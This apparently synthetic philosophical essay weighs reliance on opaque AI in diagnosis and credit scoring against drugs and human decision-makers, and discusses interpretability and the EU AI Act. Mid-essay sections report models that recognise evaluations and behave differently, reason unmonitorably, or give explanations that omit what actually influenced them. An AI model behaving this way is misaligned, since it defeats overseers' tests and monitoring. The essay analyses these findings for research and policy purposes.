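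London's own proposal is quite strict. Regulators should approve an AI system only for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers should test it on data from several places, then run a trial that compares it with ordinary care and measures what happens to patients. Evidence can come from real clinics. For example, one company made a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and tested it on 900 patients in ordinary American clinics. In 2018 the regulator allowed clinics to use it without a specialist to interpret the pictures.

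Durán and Jongsma defend a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism. For example, a doctor can be justified in believing a program's recommended dose of chemotherapy if the program is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program's results against known answers and experimental data, testing whether they depend on some quirk of the model, looking at its record in use, and asking experts. The theory doesn't settle how reliable the program must be, which is the most important question for chemotherapy.

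They also point out that doctors operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them. This comparison is weaker than the one with lithium, because physicists can explain how a scanner works, while nobody can explain a large neural network in the same way.

A doctor who believes an algorithm's result still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma say both groups could defend their choice as putting safety first.

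### A system that outperforms doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

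If these differences carried over to real patients, it would be hard to justify rejecting MAI-DxO on the grounds that nobody can fully explain it. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The study also didn't measure treatment or its results. A correct diagnosis may come too late to help or make no difference to the treatment. A system good at spotting rare diseases might also send too many people with indigestion for scans. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, but EconoTimes reported no start date.

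People who defend opaque AI by comparing it with medicines should hold it to the same standard of evidence. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, despite promising earlier results. MAI-DxO has had an excellent early result, but it lacks the decades of use and many trials that lithium has had.

One advantage of a diagnosis over a pill is that doctors can often check it before acting on it. If MAI-DxO suggests a rare infection, they can test for it without knowing how the system reached its suggestion. This is one reason to treat a system that advises doctors differently from one that acts alone. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

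### The pneumonia model

A well-known example counts against relying on accuracy alone. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model trained on the same records had learned a human-readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

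Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers realized that the neural network had probably learned this pattern, and might have learned others that nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.

Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die *given the usual care*. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed less care, and developers should test a system on the decision it will be used for.

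That is correct, but even a trial of the right decision can miss such a fault. Suppose 1,000 patients take part in each arm of a trial, and 50 in each have asthma. The numbers are invented:

| | Deaths among 50 patients with asthma | Deaths among 950 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Doctors follow the model | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Doctors follow the model except for asthma | 2 | 90 | 92 |

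The model does slightly better than usual care overall, but following it kills eight people with asthma. Researchers would see this if they analysed asthma patients separately, but a trial has hundreds of possible subgroups, and some will show bad results by chance. Someone who can read the model knows which subgroups to check and can find the fault before it kills anyone.

Caruana and his colleagues published an interpretable model for the same problem in 2015. Its graphs showed each factor's effect on the risk separately, so doctors could see and correct the error about asthma. The model was also about as accurate as the best alternatives the researchers tried.

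### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues on how the two approaches differ. An interpretable model is simple enough to follow, whereas with an explained model the black box still makes the decision and a second, simpler model approximates what it does.

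Rudin poses a dilemma for the second approach. If the simple model always agreed with the black box, we could throw the black box away. If it agrees in only 90 of 100 cases, it gives the wrong explanation in at least ten. Durán and Jongsma, who disagree with Rudin about black boxes, have a related worry that the program used to explain a black box may itself be opaque.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a system does and make better decisions with it. This seems right if the explanations help doctors predict where the system will go wrong, which researchers can test.

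Rudin also denies that we usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. When the data fit in a table, with columns such as age and blood pressure, many different models tend to predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. She helped develop a six-item score for hospital patients' risk of seizures that doctors can add up in their heads. Where Rudin is right, the hospital in London's argument can insist on a transparent system without losing more patients.

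Her argument supports a better version of step 1, which is that we shouldn't rely on something nobody can explain *when something equally good and easier to understand is available*. This version doesn't prove too much, since doctors would have some reason to prefer a new drug that worked as well as lithium, was just as safe and had a known mechanism. But it doesn't apply to MAI-DxO, because nobody has built a system that is simple enough to follow line by line and can interview patients and diagnose rare diseases as well as MAI-DxO does.

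Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that doctors may prefer a system they understand to a more accurate one they don't. If so, designers have a reason to build systems doctors understand, because accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the system. But this is a reason to find out what doctors will use, and some may be happy with a system they don't understand if it has done well in trials.

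### Hospitals, versions and tests

Someone who accepts lithium but objects to opaque AI needs an added premise, such as that a hospital may use AI in conditions unlike those of its trial. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that a neural network trained to find pneumonia on X-rays could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so identifying the hospital could help the network predict the diagnosis without using evidence from the lungs.

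But patients in drug trials also differ from later patients, who are often older and have other illnesses, so the premise is partly true of medicines too. It may be truer of AI, because hospital records vary more between New York and Copenhagen than human livers do. That is a reason to test an AI system again before using it somewhere very different, and to record how well it performs there.

A second possible difference is that AI changes with each version. Aspirin is the same drug it was in 1899, but a company can replace an AI model overnight. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement in the MAI-DxO study came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI already has newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which are probably better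 at diagnosis, but the published results don't cover them.

Flu vaccines are a closer comparison to AI than aspirin is, because manufacturers change them nearly every year. Regulators don't ask for a full new trial each time, partly because they understand how the vaccines work and can measure the antibodies that people produce. Nobody understands a large language model well enough to say which changes are minor enough to skip a full trial. But a hospital can keep using the version that passed its trial until a new one has passed too. Opacity is therefore a reason to test each update before using it, and isn't an objection to a hospital that does so.

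The third candidate is that an AI system may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. A drug can't do this, although patients and doctors can, which is why trials often hide from both who is getting the real drug.

There is now good evidence that some models recognize tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases, found by Anthropic before it released Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Recognizing a test matters if it changes what the model does, and sometimes it does. When Anthropic suppressed an earlier model's awareness of tests, that model misbehaved somewhat more often, and the late version of o3 kept its promises far more often when it expected a reward for honesty.

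This premise is true of some AI systems but not of any drug, and it weakens the test results that London relies on, as do Durán and Jongsma. A model has an obvious reason to look honest during a test of honesty, but no obvious reason to diagnose pneumonia correctly in a test and wrongly in a clinic. The premise is therefore a better objection to letting AI run a hospital's computers unsupervised than to letting it read X-rays.

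Volkswagen created a similar problem with an ordinary machine when it programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during the test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Similarly, an AI system has fewer clues that it is being tested when it is studied on real patients during ordinary work than when it is given published cases.

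### Looking inside the model

The other way to deal with a system that recognizes tests is to examine what happens inside it, which is called *interpretability* research. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

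Part of the reason is that developers may be losing an easier method, which is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer and look for signs of trouble. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

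Translating a model's internal activity into words looks more promising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a method in which one language model turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a short text. A second model then has to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activity.

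Nothing in this training directly rewards the text for being true. The translator is also a language model, so nobody can fully explain it either, as Durán and Jongsma warned. But researchers can test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its findings by other methods, and gave it to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately given bad aims. The agents did better with the translations than with the alternatives. So if the translator keeps passing such tests, we can have the same sort of reason to trust it as we have to trust lithium.

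Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

Cammarata thinks full understanding may be closer than that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread some early evidence, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. His working hypothesis is that they can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to wouldn't by itself explain a particular diagnosis, just as knowing every employee's job wouldn't tell you why a company closed a factory.

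## Opacity: AI compared with human decision-makers

Unlike patients who get better on lithium, people who are refused a bank loan want to dispute the decision, and if a neural network made it, perhaps nobody can tell them why they were refused. But nobody can look inside a loan officer's brain to see why the officer refused a loan either. If we should rely on something in high-stakes matters only when somebody can explain how it produces its results, we should stop relying on loan officers, doctors and judges as well.

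One could reply that a judge can give reasons. The strength of this reply depends on how well people can explain their own decisions and on why we want their explanations.

### A double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning roughly like this:

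1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about that.

In support of step 1, Zerilli and colleagues say that people often don't know what influenced their decisions. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than a dishevelled one. Judges have to give reasons, but biased news coverage seems to affect them about as much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest.

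Zerilli and colleagues still want companies to explain what their algorithms do, but they think a short account of which factors counted is enough. We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday night by saying that she is saving for a house, without listing her brain states. Similarly, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues object to stricter demands, such as a House of Lords committee's view in 2018 that some uses of neural networks might have to wait until the networks could produce thorough explanations.

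Hill rejects step 2, and it does look doubtful. Even if judges are as opaque as neural networks, we could demand more transparency from both.

### Stockings, job applicants and faces

The best-known evidence that people explain themselves badly comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all said no when asked whether it could have mattered.

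An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, from the same year, was closer to a loan officer's work. They had 128 students read about a woman applying for a job, and varied five facts, such as whether she had good grades and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students rated her and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The students' reports closely matched these guesses, but they mostly didn't match the real effects, except when the students were judging her intelligence. So when people explain a judgment they've made, they may be using the same common-sense theories a stranger would use to explain it.

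Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this was an unfair test. The experimenters measured an influence by comparing groups, but each participant was in only one group and couldn't know what they would have said if the applicant hadn't spilled her coffee. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection, that the stocking shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would then have affected only the order of their comparisons, and they would have been correct to deny that they chose a pair because it was on the right.

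In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues used a conjuring trick to test people's explanations of their own choices without comparing groups. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these cases, or about 26% including everyone who later claimed to have noticed. One man explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

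This experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made. But Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that nobody had asked the participants to explain their original choices, so the experiment doesn't show that those explanations would have been false.

All these experiments used small influences or nearly equal options, which left people little to cite in a good explanation. A loan officer who refuses someone with no income almost certainly knows why. The officer's reasons are least reliable in borderline cases, where applicants are also most likely to complain.

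### Do models give their real reasons?

Language models can also explain their answers, and researchers have tested these explanations in a similar way. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

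Anthropic also traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Like Nisbett's students, it gave a standard explanation instead of describing the process that had produced its answer.

A written hint is much easier to notice than the effect of looking at stockings from left to right, so the difference between 25% and none doesn't show that models are more honest than shoppers. One advantage of the model experiments is that researchers can give the same model the same question twice and change only the hint, which largely answers Smith and Miller's objection. A bank can test a credit score in the same way by changing only the applicant's name or address, but it can't do this with a loan officer,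 who would remember the first application.

Later work in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was more encouraging. When hints were so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning almost always revealed the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a good guide to how a model does tasks it can't do without writing.

This covers less than it used to, because the newer models that Lindsey describes can do more of their thinking without writing it down. On present evidence, step 1 of the double-standard argument is roughly right if it is about unprompted explanations of slight influences. It doesn't follow that human and machine explanations are equally useful to the people who receive them.

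### When we need to know how something works

In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard under which we should usually demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. They agree with Zerilli and colleagues that decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. But they add that we can inspect and redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, and that we are more responsible for what we design.

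The main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Its control software relied on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so the software kept pushing the nose down. We could say the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "wanted" to correct this. That explanation is accurate but useless to an engineer, who needs to know that one broken sensor could crash the plane.

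This shows that investigators sometimes need more than an ordinary reason. But they also need more after human errors, so they check whether a pilot was exhausted or drunk. And Boeing's software wasn't opaque, since engineers could explain exactly what it did.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about systems that really are opaque. A network that recognizes dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel colours that we can't describe in ordinary language, and a simplified description may be wrong. They conclude that we have to explain such a system by its design. Since nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, their argument better supports Rudin's advice to use a simpler model where one is good enough.

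### Reasons as promises

Peters accepts that people often make up their reasons, but argues that giving a reason changes what they do next, much as a promise can. Suppose a recruiter rejects someone for lacking experience and then hires someone with even less. Colleagues who notice will call the recruiter inconsistent. Most of us learn to avoid this criticism by acting on the reasons we have given, even if they weren't our real reasons at first.

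Some of the evidence comes from later versions of the photograph trick. When people saw the same pairs again, they tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally chosen. In another study, researchers misled people about which political statement they had agreed with. Many defended the opposite of their own view, and a week later some still held that opposite view, especially those who had given reasons for it.

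Peters contrasts this with a program that explains a black box by approximating it. Suppose a system that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program reports that it relies on age, because the two are correlated in the records. The report doesn't cause the system to start using age, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices.

Peters infers that people usually keep to their reasons because complaints about inconsistency are rare, but a refused applicant never sees the officer's other files and so can't tell whether the officer was consistent. Keeping to a reason also isn't always good, since an officer who invents a respectable excuse for a prejudice may apply it to the same sort of people for years.

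A language model also differs from the programs Peters discusses because what it writes can influence what it writes next. But if it gives a reason for refusing one applicant, it normally won't have access to that reason when it assesses the next applicant in a new conversation. Its owner could save the reason and check later decisions against it, but then the owner would be the one keeping the promise to follow it.

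### Planning and contesting

Accuracy can sometimes make up for a missing explanation, as it does with lithium. But Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to plan how to meet an institution's rules, challenge mistakes, and have a say in what the rules should be.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify bad teachers. The city used its scores to help decide whom to fire, and the teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. A good teacher with a low score could only guess how to improve it.

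People often need more than evidence to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh thinks employers should have to explain why they consider such a test relevant. She asks only for a general description of the algorithm's rules and the reasons for them, not for its details.

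Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right of this kind. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often unnecessary or unfeasible. Cordasco and Véliz focus on decisions whose standards nobody can write down in advance, which might include a publisher's choice of a first novel. If publishers had to give reasons that an outsider could check, they might choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz say that people and AI systems both face this trade-off, and that when we do owe someone a detailed explanation, we owe it for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

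The objection is weaker for loans than for novels, because a bank can say in advance that it wants borrowers with steady incomes who pay their debts.

### One refused loan

Suppose Elena, who runs a small bakery, asks for €15,000 to buy an oven, and the bank refuses.

First suppose a human officer refused Elena, telling her that she has been trading for only ten months and that the bank wants two years of accounts. She can plan to come back in fourteen months. She can also object that the bakery is older than he thinks, because she used to run it under another name. If she comes back with two years of accounts, the officer will find it awkward to refuse her again. His explanation is useful to her even if he really refused because he disliked her accent, although in that case he may find another excuse.

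Now suppose the bank decides using an opaque score, and tells her only that she got 540 and needed 600. She can't tell whether to pay off her credit card, wait, or correct an error in her records. The score may well predict repayment better than the officer does, but that doesn't help her work out what to do.

Finally, suppose the bank has tested the score and lets people appeal. It has checked how often people with each score repaid, and has lent to a few people below the limit because it couldn't otherwise learn how many good borrowers it was turning away. The bank tells Elena in a letter that two missed payments lowered her score, which would otherwise have been 610. The network is as opaque as before, but the bank can check this explanation by recalculating her score without the missed payments.

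Elena has never missed a payment. She appeals, and an employee discovers that the missed payments belong to another woman with the same name. If they had been hers, she could have explained that she was in hospital at the time, which the score could not take into account. An appeal is useful only if the employee can overrule the score.

The letter is still worse than the officer's reason in one respect. If the bank replaces the model next month, the changes that would have earned Elena 610 may no longer be enough. The bank could fix this by promising to honour its letter for a year.

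| | Officer's reason | Opaque score | Tested score with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Elena plan? | Yes | No | Yes, while the model stays the same |
| Can she correct a mistake? | Yes, if the officer listens | Only by guessing | Yes |
| Can the bank check the explanation? | Hardly | There isn't one | Yes, by running the score again |

### Article 86

European law gives Elena some of this, although the newest part isn't fully in effect yet. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be classed as high-risk under the Act because of its use, and assessing creditworthiness is one such use.

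In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions, so the right to explanation is formally in force. But the rules that determine which of these systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, a date that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the delay. Until December 2027, a bank can argue that its credit score isn't yet a high-risk system and that it owes Elena nothing under Article 86.

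She may have better luck with the EU's older data protection law, which covers fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025 it ruled on an Austrian customer who couldn't get a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Sending her a formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

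The older law also lets people contest such a decision and have a human review it. Article 86 only gives them a right to an explanation, so under that article alone Elena would learn about the missed payments, but no one would have to correct them.

### Which bureaucracies are any better?

Someone who accepts human decision-makers but objects to opaque AI could add any of three premises: one system's error repeats across millions of cases, the system isn't bound by the reasons it gives, and nobody can be questioned about its decisions. All three can apply to a credit-scoring system but not to a single loan officer. But they may also apply to large bureaucracies, which make many of the decisions that affect us.

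| Added premise | One loan officer | Opaque score | Large bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error repeats across millions of cases | No | Yes, if it is widely used | Yes |
| Its reasons don't bind it | Only partly true | Usually true | Less true where it has published rules |
| Nobody can be questioned | No | Yes, unless the owner appoints someone | Often |

Repetition matters even if the system makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a million people who would repay a loan each apply to three banks. If loan officers wrongly refuse 4% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three banks will refuse

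$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.04^3 = 64$$

people. If the banks all use the same score, which wrongly refuses only 2%, they will shut out 20,000. Real officers' mistakes aren't independent, because they may share a prejudice, so the true difference would be smaller.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's rulings, also affect millions of people. They think we should demand more transparency when more is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. The history of American mortgages supports them. In the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration, which insured home loans across the country, instructed its valuers to mark down racially mixed neighbourhoods. This rule did far more damage than one bigoted loan officer could have done. But critics could quote it because it was written in a manual. If a neural network learned the same pattern from old loans,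 there would be no written rule to quote, and someone would have to discover the pattern by testing.

The premise about binding reasons distinguishes AI from bureaucracies somewhat better. A ministry that publishes its reasons creates expectations that a court may enforce. But different clerks can give different reasons for the same refusal, and the clerk who writes the letter may have had no part in the decision.

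Vredenburgh says her argument applies to any opaque institution. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which no computer is involved and Josef K. never learns what he is accused of. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that even an opaque system can support high-risk decisions if people do more than check its outputs and can still explain what they decided. This condition would rule out a bank employee who approves whatever the score recommends, or a clerk who can only read out what is on the screen.

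Tax offices are large and hard to understand, but instead of abolishing them, people have won published rules, written reasons and rights of appeal. The same reasoning supports demanding these protections from anyone who uses an opaque score. A bank can promise to honour its explanations and can employ someone to hear appeals. But it can't stop the same error from affecting an applicant at every other bank, because that depends on which scores those banks use.
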